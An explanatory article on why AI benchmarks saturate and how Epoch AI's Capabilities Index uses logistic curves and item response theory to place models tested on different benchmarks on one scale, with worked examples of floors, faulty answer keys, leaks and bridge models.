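# Combining saturating AI benchmarks into one capability index

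## Benchmarks, saturation and the search for a common scale

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks on which researchers score AI models, usually from 0% to 100%. Benchmarks provide much of the quantitative evidence on the speed of AI progress, but each is useful only for a while. When a hard benchmark is new, every model scores poorly. A few years later, the best models get nearly everything right, and their scores no longer show which of them is better. Researchers call this saturation. To track progress for longer, some of them combine many benchmarks into a composite index, which gives each model a single number. One example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, which uses statistical methods from educational testing to put old and new benchmarks on one scale.

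### What a score means

On most benchmarks, the score is the share of tasks that a model gets right. FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of 338 advanced mathematics problems, works this way. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the model may reason at length and run Python code, and must then submit a short program that returns the answer. A correct answer earns one point, and a wrong or missing answer earns zero. Only the answer is graded, so a model that finds it through a numerical shortcut gets the same credit as one that proves it.

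A benchmark score depends on both the model and its set-up, meaning the software around it, the tools it may use and the computing power it is allowed. Changing the set-up can change the score a lot. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 99.9% for the company's new model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports 62.7% with the foundation's own standard software. Chance also affects which problems a model solves. GPT-5 Pro, an earlier OpenAI model, solved six of the 48 problems in the hardest part of FrontierMath on each of two runs, but Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* counts eight different problems solved across the two.

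Few benchmarks can use the whole range from 0% to 100%. The lower limit, or floor, is the score a model reaches by guessing. With four options per question the floor is 25%, as Epoch AI points out in an explanation of its index. Other benchmarks, such as Humanity's Last Exam, have a floor near zero. Of its 2,500 expert-level questions in over a hundred subjects, 24% offer five or more options and the rest require an exact answer, so blind guessing would earn about 5% at most. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) report that four of the models they initially tested scored less than that, from 2.7% for GPT-4o to 4.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Such low scores are not very surprising, because the organisers had admitted a question only if leading models failed on it or, for multiple choice, did worse on average than chance. Phan and colleagues warn that small movements close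 to zero are not strong evidence of progress.

Models of different ability can get the same score on a benchmark that is too hard for all of them. *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reports that in July 2025, Grok 3 and GPT-4.1 both scored 0% on the hardest FrontierMath problems. On an easier test, a mock US competition exam, Grok 3 solved 56% of the problems and GPT-4.1 solved 38%.

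Benchmark scores have a ceiling, and errors in the questions often keep it below 100%. If the answer key is wrong, a model that solves the problem loses the point. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes a sample problem with a mistake in its wording, where several models correctly solved the problem as written rather than the one its author intended. When Epoch AI revised FrontierMath in June 2026, it addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12.

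### FrontierMath Tier 4 and Humanity's Last Exam

FrontierMath was itself a response to saturation. By 2024 older mathematics benchmarks such as GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, hardly separated the leading models any more. Epoch AI and more than 60 mathematicians wrote new problems, and the best models at first solved fewer than 2% of them. Reasoning models soon made headway, so in July 2025 Epoch AI added Tier 4: fifty research-level problems, each of which came out of weeks of work, mostly by professors and postdoctoral researchers. The best score at its launch was about 5%, as reported by henry (2026), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, an article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. (Wolf gives 6.3% for OpenAI's o4-mini, which matches three of the 48 problems that Epoch AI keeps private.)

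The record then climbed quickly. GPT-5 Pro reached 13%. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* put GPT-5.2 Pro at 31%, up from a previous best of 19%, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* put GPT-5.4 Pro at 38%. After the June 2026 revision, which left 41 private problems in the tier, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0% and Claude Fable 5 scored 90.2%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, the equivalent of 40 out of 41. It also solved the one problem that no model had solved before, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote that problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to Pantone's own.

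Part of the rise from 38% to 83% probably came from corrections to the test rather than improvements in the models. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency's blog, reports that Epoch AI found all models scored higher on the corrected problems, while their ranking changed little. This would be expected if the errors had caused right answers to be marked wrong.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the original 48 private Tier 4 problems, so its models may have been trained on them. The results for GPT-5.4 Pro do not suggest this, since it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it could not.

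Scores on Humanity's Last Exam have also risen, but the exam is not yet saturated. In the paper of early 2025, the best score on the full set was 8.0%, by OpenAI's o1. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools in November 2026. The two scores are not fully comparable, because Phan and colleagues used a plain prompt that asked for reasoning and an answer. In a comparison by R&D World (2026), tools raised Claude Mythos 5's score by 5.5 percentage points, from 59.0% to 64.5%, and GPT-5.5's by almost 11. Even so, most of the rise since 2025 must come from better models. The exam can still separate strong models from weaker ones, but scores have less room to rise. How much room is left is hard to say, because experts disagree about some of the answers.

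Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, tried to measure how common saturation is. They call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically alike and close to its ceiling. When the top models are alike but score low, they call this stagnation, because a better model may still pull ahead. For each of 60 text benchmarks, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the statistical uncertainty of that gap. They turned this ratio, R, into an index, exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to its uncertainty. The index was 0.7 or more on 29 of the 60 benchmarks, which they class as high or very high saturation.

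That count is less reliable than it sounds. The index measures only how tightly the top models cluster, so a stagnant benchmark can also get a high value. The index also depends on how much weight it gives to a benchmark's number of questions. When the researchers changed that weight, fewer than a quarter of the benchmarks stayed in the same class, though the overall ranking changed little. The finding that benchmarks with more questions tended to be less saturated looks more reliable, as one would expect if a larger sample can resolve smaller differences between models. Keeping the questions private made no visible difference to saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks did so.

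### Why old and new models are hard to compare

Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. A chart of any single benchmark therefore covers only a short period, and much of it is uninformative. Real improvement barely changes the scores while all models are near the floor. Scores level off near the ceiling, which looks like a slowdown in AI but may not be one. Researchers then move to a harder benchmark, where scores start low again. FrontierMath already has such a successor, a set of 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, of which GPT-6 Astra solved two.

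As a result, benchmark scores form many short series rather than one long one. For example, in the scores that Epoch AI has published for three mathematics benchmarks, Llama 2-7B, a small model that Meta released in July 2023, has only one result, 17% on GSM8K. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, has no GSM8K result, but at medium effort it scored 87% on the mock competition exam and 25% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath. The 17% and 87% alone are not enough to calculate the distance between the two models, because they are scores on different questions.

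A third model, the first version of GPT-4 from March 2023, can help because it took both tests, scoring 92% on GSM8K and 1% on the mock exam. So the mock exam is far harder, and GPT-4 is well ahead of Llama 2-7B and well behind GPT-5. This gives an order but not good distances, since 92% is close to the ceiling of one test and 1% is close to the floor of the other. Getting good distances requires a rule for converting percentages into steps of equal size.

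### The logistic function and the logit

The usual rule is based on the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Its graph is an S-curve that rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off. The inverse function, the logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), converts a score p to its horizontal distance from the curve's midpoint at 50%.

| Score | Logit |
|---|---|
| 27% | −1 |
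| 50% | 0 |
| 73% | 1 |
| 88% | 2 |

On the logit scale, the step from 50% to 73% is the same size as the step from 73% to 88%. Each is about one logit, although the first is 23 percentage points and the second is 15. One more logit raises the score to about 95%. The same progress in logits adds fewer percentage points as a score approaches 100%.

The logit also quantifies the problem with saturated benchmarks. On a test of 41 problems, the size of FrontierMath Tier 4, going from 20 correct answers to 21 raises the logit by 0.10. Going from 39 to 40 raises it by 0.72, about seven times as much, though either gain may come from one lucky answer. At 41 out of 41 the logit is infinite, and we can't tell from the score whether the model is slightly or enormously too good for the test. Scores near zero have the same problem in reverse.

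The plain logistic function runs from 0% to 100%, so it fits a benchmark only if random guessing scores 0% and the answer key has no errors. On a four-option test, a model that guesses at random scores 25% on average, which the logit converts to −1.1, as though the model were only a little below the midpoint.

### Item response theory

Examiners had to compare scores from different tests long before AI researchers did. Students sit different versions of an exam in different years, and 70% on a hard version is worth more than 70% on an easy one. Examiners deal with this using item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that estimate the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Frederic Lord, at the Educational Testing Service in the United States, and the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch did some of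 the founding work in the 1950s and 1960s.

In Rasch's version, the simplest, a person of ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability σ(θ − b). This probability is 50% when ability equals difficulty and 73% when ability is one unit higher. Because the formula depends only on the difference between the two, people and questions can be placed on the same scale. For example, if all the questions within each exam are equally hard, a student who gets 73% on an easy exam and 27% on a hard one is one unit above the first and one unit below the second. The exams are therefore two units apart, and an examiner can use that gap to compare students who each took only one of them. More elaborate versions also give each question a slope, which reflects how sharply it separates strong test-takers from weak ones.

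Epoch AI's index adapts this idea to AI. It treats models as the students and a model's percentage score on a whole benchmark as its result on a single question.

### A straight line out of S-curves

The resulting scale, the ECI, fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra. The best models of these years lie close to a straight line when plotted over time, even though scores on each benchmark in the index level off near the bottom and top of its range.

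A straight line in a combined capability index may mean that AI capability has grown at a steady pace, with each benchmark capturing part of the growth, or it may be a product of the method. If scores on a benchmark follow a logistic curve over time, σ(k(t − t₀)), then their logit is k(t − t₀), which is a straight line in t. A method built on the logistic function will therefore straighten such a curve whatever the scores measure. The algebra does not guarantee that the pieces from successive benchmarks will join into one line with a single slope, but people choose which benchmarks go into the index, and that choice could affect how the pieces fit together.

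## Why scores on one benchmark follow an S-curve

The ECI relies on the logistic function, so it depends on scores on a single benchmark following an S-curve. This shape comes mostly from how the tasks vary in difficulty. A typical benchmark has a few easy tasks, many of medium difficulty and a few very hard ones, so steady improvement in AI models adds few points at first, then many, then few again.

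### A benchmark as a distribution of difficulties

Suppose every task has a difficulty, b, on the same scale as a model's capability, C, and a model solves every task with b below C and no others. Its score is then the share of tasks with b below C. As a function of C, this share is called the cumulative distribution of the difficulties. If capability rises by the same amount each year, a chart of scores over time follows that distribution and is steepest where the most tasks have similar difficulties.

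Real models fail some easy tasks and solve some hard ones. Item response theory allows for this by giving each task a smooth curve, σ(C − b), for the chance of success. The benchmark score is the average of these curves. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) writes this average as an integral, S = ∫ s(z) dν(z), where s(z) is the model's chance of solving a task of difficulty z and ν is the distribution of difficulties in the benchmark. The same models can therefore produce differently shaped curves on two benchmarks in the same subject because the benchmarks contain different mixtures of easy and hard tasks.

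A wide spread of task difficulties makes the benchmark's curve shallower. The logistic curve for a single task corresponds to random variation with a standard deviation of about 1.8 logits. If the difficulties also have a standard deviation of 1.8 logits, the variances add, the total standard deviation is about 2.6, and the benchmark's curve is roughly 30% less steep than the curve for one task. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which introduced the method behind the ECI, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) interpret a benchmark's slope, α, in this way, with a high α meaning that the tasks are about equally hard.

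Some experiments support this picture. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey et al., 2026) made benchmarks easier by showing models part of a worked solution. It tested a family of models trained in the same way with increasing amounts of compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). On GSM8K, the models scored close to zero until training compute reached 10²² FLOP. When shown a solution with half its words hidden, every model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP upwards scored above 7%. More help moved the S-curve to the left, and the curves for different amounts of help rarely crossed. The paper also cites a study of board games (Jones, 2021) in which changing the size of the board shifted the curve without changing its shape.

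### Logistic, Gaussian, lopsided and stepped curves

The curve is exactly logistic if all the tasks are equally hard and each follows σ(C − b). It is also logistic if models are perfectly consistent and task difficulties have a logistic distribution. If models are perfectly consistent but difficulties are normally distributed, the curve is a cumulative Gaussian instead. We might expect normally distributed difficulties where many small, independent factors add up to make a task hard.

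The logistic and Gaussian curves are almost impossible to tell apart in practice. With suitable scaling, they never differ by more than one percentage point. Three standard deviations above the midpoint, the Gaussian curve is at 99.9% and the logistic curve is at 99.4%, a difference of one question in 200.

If question difficulties were evenly spread, scores would rise in a straight line from 0% to 100%, with a sharp corner at each end if models are consistent. Ho and colleagues tried such a line in place of the logistic curve on their 1,324 benchmark scores. The line explained 86.8% of the variance, compared with 86.4% for the logistic curve, and was about as good at predicting scores left out of the fit. Benchmark data therefore support a curve that rises in the middle and flattens at the ends, but they do not show that the curve is logistic.

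If most tasks are easy and a minority are very hard, scores rise fast and then slowly approach the ceiling. If the difficulties form two separate clusters, the curve flattens between them. Suppose half the tasks lie three logits below zero and the other half three logits above. The score rises by about 13 percentage points per logit as capability passes through either cluster, but by less than 5 points per logit halfway between them. A chart of that benchmark would show a slowdown followed by a recovery, even if capability had grown steadily.

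Sun and colleagues measured how common such irregularities are on 25 benchmarks, from mathematics and coding to medicine. For most of the benchmarks, they ran 12 language models of very different sizes, with up to 32 attempts at each question. For those with longer, multi-step tasks, they used published results. They then estimated each task's difficulty with Rasch's version of IRT and rescaled the difficulties within each benchmark to run from 0 to 1.

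Their measure of mismatch is the average distance the tasks would have to move to be spread evenly. It was at least 0.10 on ten of the 25 benchmarks and highest on ScienceQA, at 0.178. An ordinary bell-shaped distribution also differs from an even one, so a high value doesn't prove that the curve is lopsided.

The gaps are more informative. On eight benchmarks, at least a tenth of the difficulty range contained no tasks. Small benchmarks had the largest gaps, such as 0.217 for AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems. But HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, still had a gap of 0.165. Sun and colleagues prove that if a model improves only on tasks whose difficulty falls in such a gap, the benchmark may miss the improvement no matter how many times one repeats the test.

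This worst case may be rare. In the Rasch model, which the researchers used to estimate difficulty, a more capable AI model does better on tasks of every difficulty, so some of the improvement would show up in tasks on either side of the gap. Gaps are also fairly easy to fill. The researchers had a language model rewrite existing questions to a chosen difficulty, and adding three questions to each of eight benchmarks shrank the combined size of the three largest gaps by 21% to 39%.

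### How long the climb takes

For a logistic benchmark, we can calculate how long scores take to rise. The expected score is σ(α(C − D)), where D is the benchmark's difficulty. A score of 10% has a logit of −2.197 and a score of 90% has a logit of +2.197, so α(C − D) must increase by 4.39. If capability grows by r a year, this takes

T = 4.39 / (αr) years.

Ho and colleagues estimate that the capability of the best models grew by r = 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.67. On their scale, which differs from that of the published ECI, 0.55 is about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. At this rate, scores on a benchmark with a slope of 4 take two years to rise from 10% to 90%, and scores on one with a slope of 2 take four years.

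| Score | Time from midpoint, α = 4 | Time from midpoint, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.1 years before | 4.2 years before |
| 10% | 1.0 year before | 2.0 years before |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 1.0 year after | 2.0 years after |
| 99% | 2.1 years after | 4.2 years after |

On the steeper benchmark, the score takes 13 months to rise from 1% to 10%, then rises from 10% to 55% in the next 13 months. Someone watching only the percentages would conclude that progress had become five times faster, although capability grew at the same rate in both periods.

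In this formula, scores on a single benchmark over time determine only the product αr, so a fast climb may come from rapid progress or from tasks that are all about equally hard. The FrontierMath Tier 4 record rose from about 5% to 97.6% in 14 months, which is about 5.7 logits a year. With r = 0.55, this would require a slope of more than 10. A faster rate of progress would also explain the rise, and the correction of faulty problems in June 2026 would explain part of it. To separate these explanations, we need an estimate of the slope that doesn't depend on time, which has to come from comparing models across several benchmarks.

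### Training compute and calendar time

Some researchers plot benchmark scores against the date, and others plot them against the compute used to train each model, usually on a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the compute by the same factor. The two S-curves look alike, but either can change without the other.

Ho and colleagues link capability C to training compute F with the equation C = k ln F + b, where b now stands for the quality of the algorithms and data, not the difficulty of a task. From three families of Meta's Llama models, they estimate that k is 0.168. With algorithms held fixed, going from 10% to 90% on a benchmark with a slope of 4 would then take about 700 times as much compute. This figure is very uncertain because the three families gave values of k from 0.12 to 0.20, which correspond to about 9,400 and 240 times as much compute, respectively.

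Capability also rises over time because algorithms improve, which Ho and colleagues estimate adds about 0.30 units a year. The remaining 0.25 of the 0.55 total is what we would expect if training compute grew about 4.5-fold a year. If compute stopped growing while algorithms kept improving at the same pace, scores would take 3.7 years instead of two to climb from 10% to 90%. The curve of score against compute for a given training method would not change.

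Newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so fitting a single line to models from different years attributes some of the algorithmic progress to compute. When Ho and colleagues fitted all their models together, they got k = 0.22 instead of 0.168.

Much of the earlier research concerned compute. *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), by David Owen, starts from a model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text and falls smoothly as developers add compute. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), Owen estimated the loss from known scaling laws, then fitted S-curves linking it to scores on BIG-Bench and MMLU, two broad collections of test questions. Ho and colleagues summarise his result as showing that performance is moderately predictable.

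*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from Apple, predicts scores directly from compute, without using the loss. Its formula is −ln Q = A/F^γ, where Q is accuracy, F is compute, and A and γ are constants fitted to each benchmark. This also gives an S-curve, but an asymmetric one that is steepest at 37% accuracy. On a logarithmic compute scale, the distance from 50% to 90% is 57% longer than the distance from 10% to 50%. On twelve benchmarks, forecasts for models with up to 6.7 times more compute than those in the fit were off by 2.0 percentage points on average. GSM8K had the largest error, at 5.6 points. The researchers trained all the models themselves, so the forecasts were tested on models that varied much less than those from rival companies.

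### The choice of metric

Some benchmark scores seem to jump as models grow. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that such jumps may come from how researchers score the answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that all-or-nothing measures such as exact match can rise sharply while the underlying probabilities change smoothly.

If a problem has ten steps that must all be right, a model that gets each step right 70% of the time solves the whole problem 3% of the time. At 90% per step it succeeds on 35% of attempts, and at 99% on 90%. Gradual improvement per step therefore adds few solved problems until the steps are nearly reliable. Averaging over tasks with different numbers of steps would smooth out the rise, since each task's success rate starts to climb at a different level of per-step accuracy.

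In a follow-up paper, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues traced which steps in scoring multiple-choice tests make results harder to predict. They evaluated five families of models on twelve benchmarks and calculated, for each question, how closely the result tracked training compute. On the ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the logarithm of the probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the questions. When they instead measured that probability relative to the other options, the share fell to 40%. Scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

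Accuracy is hard to forecast because it depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers as well as the right one. If a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 20% to 30%, but raises that of a wrong answer from 15% to 35%, it now gets the question wrong. This finding is about single questions, however. Schaeffer and colleagues also cite work in which trends became clearer when researchers combined dozens of benchmarks.

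Other researchers doubt that metrics explain all the jumps. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that scores on MMLU and on C-Eval, another multiple-choice exam, began to improve only once a model's loss fell below a certain threshold. The same threshold appeared with continuous measures, including the probability of the correct answer. This could happen if nearly all the questions on an exam require the same skill, because a model without it could solve hardly any of them. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reviews the later evidence and concludes that well-chosen metrics reduce the irregularity but do not remove it.

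Researchers disagree about how regular these curves are. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data on loss and task performance. After a suitable transformation, a linear trend fit closely in only 39% of cases, and small changes to the experiment could alter the trend completely. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that no simple family of curves fits every task. Its neural network, which assumed no particular curve shape, outperformed logistic scaling laws by 44% on average across 66 tasks. The logistic curve is therefore a useful approximation for many benchmarks but a poor one for some.

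### Forecasting before the steep part

Even where the logistic curve is the right model, early scores are of little use for predicting the rest of it, because σ(x) is almost equal to the exponential eˣ near the floor. With α = 4 and r = 0.55, scores near zero double about every four months, but they don't show when the doubling will stop or at what level.

Chance makes this worse. If the best model solves one of a benchmark's 50 questions this year and the best model next year solves two, a logistic curve through these scores reaches 50% about four and a half years after the second. If the second model had solved a third question by luck, the curve would reach 50% in less than two and a half years, about two years sooner.

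van Adrichem and colleagues give a real example. They fitted a plain S-curve to the two smallest models in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and used it to forecast the score of a much larger one on AIME, a mathematics competition. The forecast was close to 100% and the actual score was 12%, an error of 88 percentage points. Such errors can go either way. On GSM8K the same kind of forecast was 13 points too low for a model that scored 25.9%.

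The researchers addressed this with the hints described above. With enough help, even weak models solve some problems, which puts them on the steep part of the curve for an easier version of the benchmark. The researchers fitted one S-curve to both model size and amount of help, then used it to predict scores without help. For the Qwen2.5 model, the error fell from 88 points to 3, and across all their forecasts the median error fell from 21 points to 4.3. The method requires a reliable worked solution for every problem, which may be hard to get for tasks at the limit of what experts can do.

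Without such help, forecasters need models that are fairly close to the target in compute. On the benchmark studied in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025), forecasts of ordinary pass rates were reliable only if the largest model in the fit had at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. Leaving out early data can also make fits more stable. For this reason, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), which fits S-curves to a later stage of training in which models learn from rewards, excludes roughly the first 1,500 hours of processor time.

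The same problem affects estimates of how hard a new benchmark is. When nearly all models score close to zero, the data show that the benchmark is hard but not how hard. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason.

### Floors, faulty questions and leaked answers

With the 25% floor of a four-option test, the expected score becomes 0.25 + 0.75σ(α(C − D)), so the score rises from 32.5% to 92.5% as the logistic part rises from 10% to 90%. Fitting a plain logistic curve to those two scores gives a slope about 26% too low. It also makes the benchmark look too easy, because models score 50% when the logistic part is only 33%.

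The usual correction is to subtract the guessing score and rescale the remainder to run from 0 to 1. Krajewski and colleagues do this, but they estimate the guessing score by training ten very small models and averaging their scores, rather than assuming it is one divided by the number of options. They also drop results less than five percentage points above the guessing score, where the noise is too large for a good fit.

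Faulty questions distort the top of the curve. If 8% of the questions have wrong answer keys, no model can score above 92%. When successive models improve from solving 90% of the sound questions to solving 99%, the overall score rises from 83% to 91%. The real gain is 2.4 logits, but the gain calculated from the overall scores is only about 0.75. On a chart, this looks like a slowdown in AI. A fit can allow for the errors by including a lower ceiling, but that ceiling can't be estimated from the scores alone until they have begun to level off.

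Models can also learn test questions or their answers during training. If a model could solve 5% of a benchmark's tasks without memorisation, memorising a fifth of the benchmark raises its score to 24%, which is equivalent to ten months of progress at α = 4 and r = 0.55. If it could solve 50%, its score rises to 60%, equivalent to only about two months. Memorised answers therefore distort capability estimates most on a hard benchmark where scores are still low. They can also make the curve too steep, because only models trained after the questions became public can benefit.

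Leaks are hard to prove from scores alone. Schaeffer and colleagues noticed that one of their five model families behaved a little differently from the others and suspected that its training data included benchmark questions, but they did not test this. Faulty questions and leaks can occur together. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's review of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. OpenAI found that some of the automatic checks rejected working solutions, and concluded that scores increasingly reflected how much of the relevant code was in the models' training data.

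### Saturation in practice

If capability keeps rising, every benchmark should eventually saturate, and older ones should be further along. Akhtar and colleagues tested this on their 60 benchmarks, 14 of which were in the study's highest saturation class. They drew many of their candidate benchmarks from 61 reports that AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. A team of 23 researchers then recorded 14 properties of each benchmark, such as its age, languages and answer format.

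Age had a weaker effect than one might expect. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, but the trend was not statistically significant. In a regression that included the other properties, age and the number of questions had the most consistent effects. The trend may be weak partly because age is a poor guide to a benchmark's position on its S-curve. Scores on a new benchmark of easy tasks can start near the ceiling, while scores on an old benchmark that was far too hard may have only just reached the steep part of the curve.

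Other properties mattered less than people often assume. Benchmarks with multiple-choice or other fixed answers were no more saturated than those with open-ended ones. Multilingual benchmarks seemed to last longer than English-only ones, but they were 16 months younger on average. Benchmarks made by experts appeared less saturated than others of the same age. Two-thirds of the 60 benchmarks had documented problems such as wrong answers or leaked questions. These were more often saturated, but they were also older, so the study cannot show whether the problems caused the saturation.

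The way models solve the tasks in a saturated benchmark may still provide useful information. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested this on past models in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. For each half-year, the researchers treated the tasks that the three best models of the previous half-year had all solved as a saturated benchmark. They then tried to predict how capable newer models were on the remaining, harder tasks, using only those models' correct solutions to the saturated benchmark so that scores could play no role.

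The best method was to have a language model compare two solutions at a time and judge which came from the more capable model. For 16 models released in late 2025 and early 2026, its mean squared error was 0.26, against 1.37 for a baseline. Simpler features, such as the length and style of the solutions, did not do significantly better than the baseline. But the baseline was easy to beat, because it assigned every new model the average capability of the previous half-year's models and so allowed for no progress. The best method's advantage over the baseline was statistically significant only in coding and cybersecurity, not in science or mathematics.

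The method failed on the first reasoning models of early 2025, a new kind of model that works through a problem at length before answering. These models were far better at mathematics than their predecessors, and the judge underestimated five of them by 2.1 to 3.0 units on the IRT scale. Hiding their reasoning from the judge roughly halved the squared error, but it was still far larger than for ordinary models of the same period.

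## How separate benchmarks are fitted to one scale

To compare models tested on different benchmarks, we need to know how much harder one benchmark is than another. Average scores are a poor guide because models tested on a hard benchmark tend to be stronger than those tested on an easy one. Sun and colleagues make the same point about single questions, whose difficulty depends on how capable the failing models are as well as how many fail. But we judge a model's capability mainly by its scores, which also depend on the benchmark's difficulty, so we cannot estimate either one first. Ho and colleagues therefore estimate the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together, as item response theory does for students and questions.

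They apply the logistic formula from the previous section to each model m and benchmark b:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)).

The fit estimates a capability C for each model, and a difficulty D and slope α for each benchmark. Ho and colleagues compare this to chess, where both players and puzzles can have Elo ratings. They started from the simpler idea that scores rise linearly with capability between 0% and 100%, and chose the logistic function because it makes the transitions at those limits smooth. The equation doesn't include release dates or training compute, so any trend over time must come from the scores.

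The slope determines how wide a range of models a benchmark can separate. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which describes the current version of the index, compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, so a model needs about 13 more ECI points to raise its score from 20% to 80%. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, so the same increase takes about 35 points.

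### A bridge between two tests

To see how the linking works, suppose there are two tests, an easy one called A and a hard one called B, both with a slope of 1. Model 1 took only A, model 3 took only B, and model 2 took both, which makes it a bridge model. Scores depend only on the gaps between capability and difficulty, so we can choose any zero point for the scale, and we set the difficulty of A to 0.

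1. Model 1 scores 50% on A. The logit of 50% is 0, so its capability equals A's difficulty, which is 0.
2. Model 2 scores 88% on A. The logit is 2, so its capability is 2.
3. Model 2 scores 27% on B. The logit is −1, so B's difficulty is one unit above model 2's capability, at 3.
4. Model 3 scores 73% on B. The logit is 1, so its capability is one unit above B's difficulty, at 4.

| | Capability | Score on A (difficulty 0) | Score on B (difficulty 3) |
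|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0 | 50% | 5% (predicted) |
| Model 2 | 2 | 88% | 27% |
| Model 3 | 4 | 98% (predicted) | 73% |

Models 1 and 3 have no test in common, but the method places them four units apart. It also predicts the two missing scores, so anyone who runs those tests can check the predictions.

Some real models link many more benchmarks than this. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) builds a similar scale using results from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. In its data, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o has results on 17 tests or test versions spanning 2024 to 2026.

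### Errors near the ceiling

In the example, model 2 is the only link between the tests, so an error in either of its scores distorts the comparison. Suppose model 2 scores 92% on A by luck, instead of 88%. The logit of 92% is about 2.4, so model 2's capability comes out as 2.4 instead of 2, B's difficulty as 3.4 and model 3's capability as 4.4. The distance between models 2 and 3 is still right, because it depends only on their scores on B, but both models seem further ahead of model 1 than they are.

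Errors of this size are common. If A has 100 questions, a score of 88% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, or 0.31 logits. The standard error in logits grows as scores approach the ceiling, from 0.20 at 50% to 0.71 at 98%. A bridge model often scores close to the ceiling of the easier test, because it also has to be strong enough to solve some of the harder one.

Using more bridge models makes the estimated distance between the two tests more precise. If B also has 100 questions, the standard error is 0.38 units with one bridge model like model 2 and 0.12 units with ten, assuming the models' errors are independent. But some errors affect all models in the same way. If 4% of A's answer key is wrong, a model that scores 88% on A has solved about 92% of the correctly keyed questions. Every bridge model at that level will make B look about 0.4 units too easy relative to A, and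 adding more of them won't reduce this error.

Partly for this reason, Epoch AI now includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. If a model qualifies, Epoch AI also uses its scores outside that range.

### Why an unknown slope needs a second bridge

The example assumed that both slopes were 1. In practice we have to estimate the slopes as well, and then a single bridge model is not enough. If B's slope is unknown, each row of this table fits all four scores exactly:

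| Slope of B | Difficulty of B | Capability of model 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 6 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 3 |

Two scores on B are not enough to determine three unknowns: B's slope, B's difficulty and model 3's capability. A second bridge model solves this. Suppose model 4 scores 95% on A, which puts its capability at about 3, one unit above model 2. If it scores 50% on B, its logit on B is one higher than model 2's, so one unit of capability adds one logit and the slope is 1. If it scores 73% on B, its logit is two higher and the slope is 2.

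This works only if the two bridge models differ in capability. If model 4 had the same scores as model 2, it would make the existing link more certain but would not help estimate the slope. A larger gap gives a better estimate of the slope, but it also pushes the stronger model closer to A's ceiling. Suppose that model 4 scores 50% on B but is slightly unlucky on A, with 93% instead of 95%. Its capability then comes out as 2.6 instead of 3, B's slope as 1.7 instead of 1, and model 3's capability as 3.2 instead of 4. The error of two percentage points on A shrinks the estimated distance between models 2 and 3 by about 40%.

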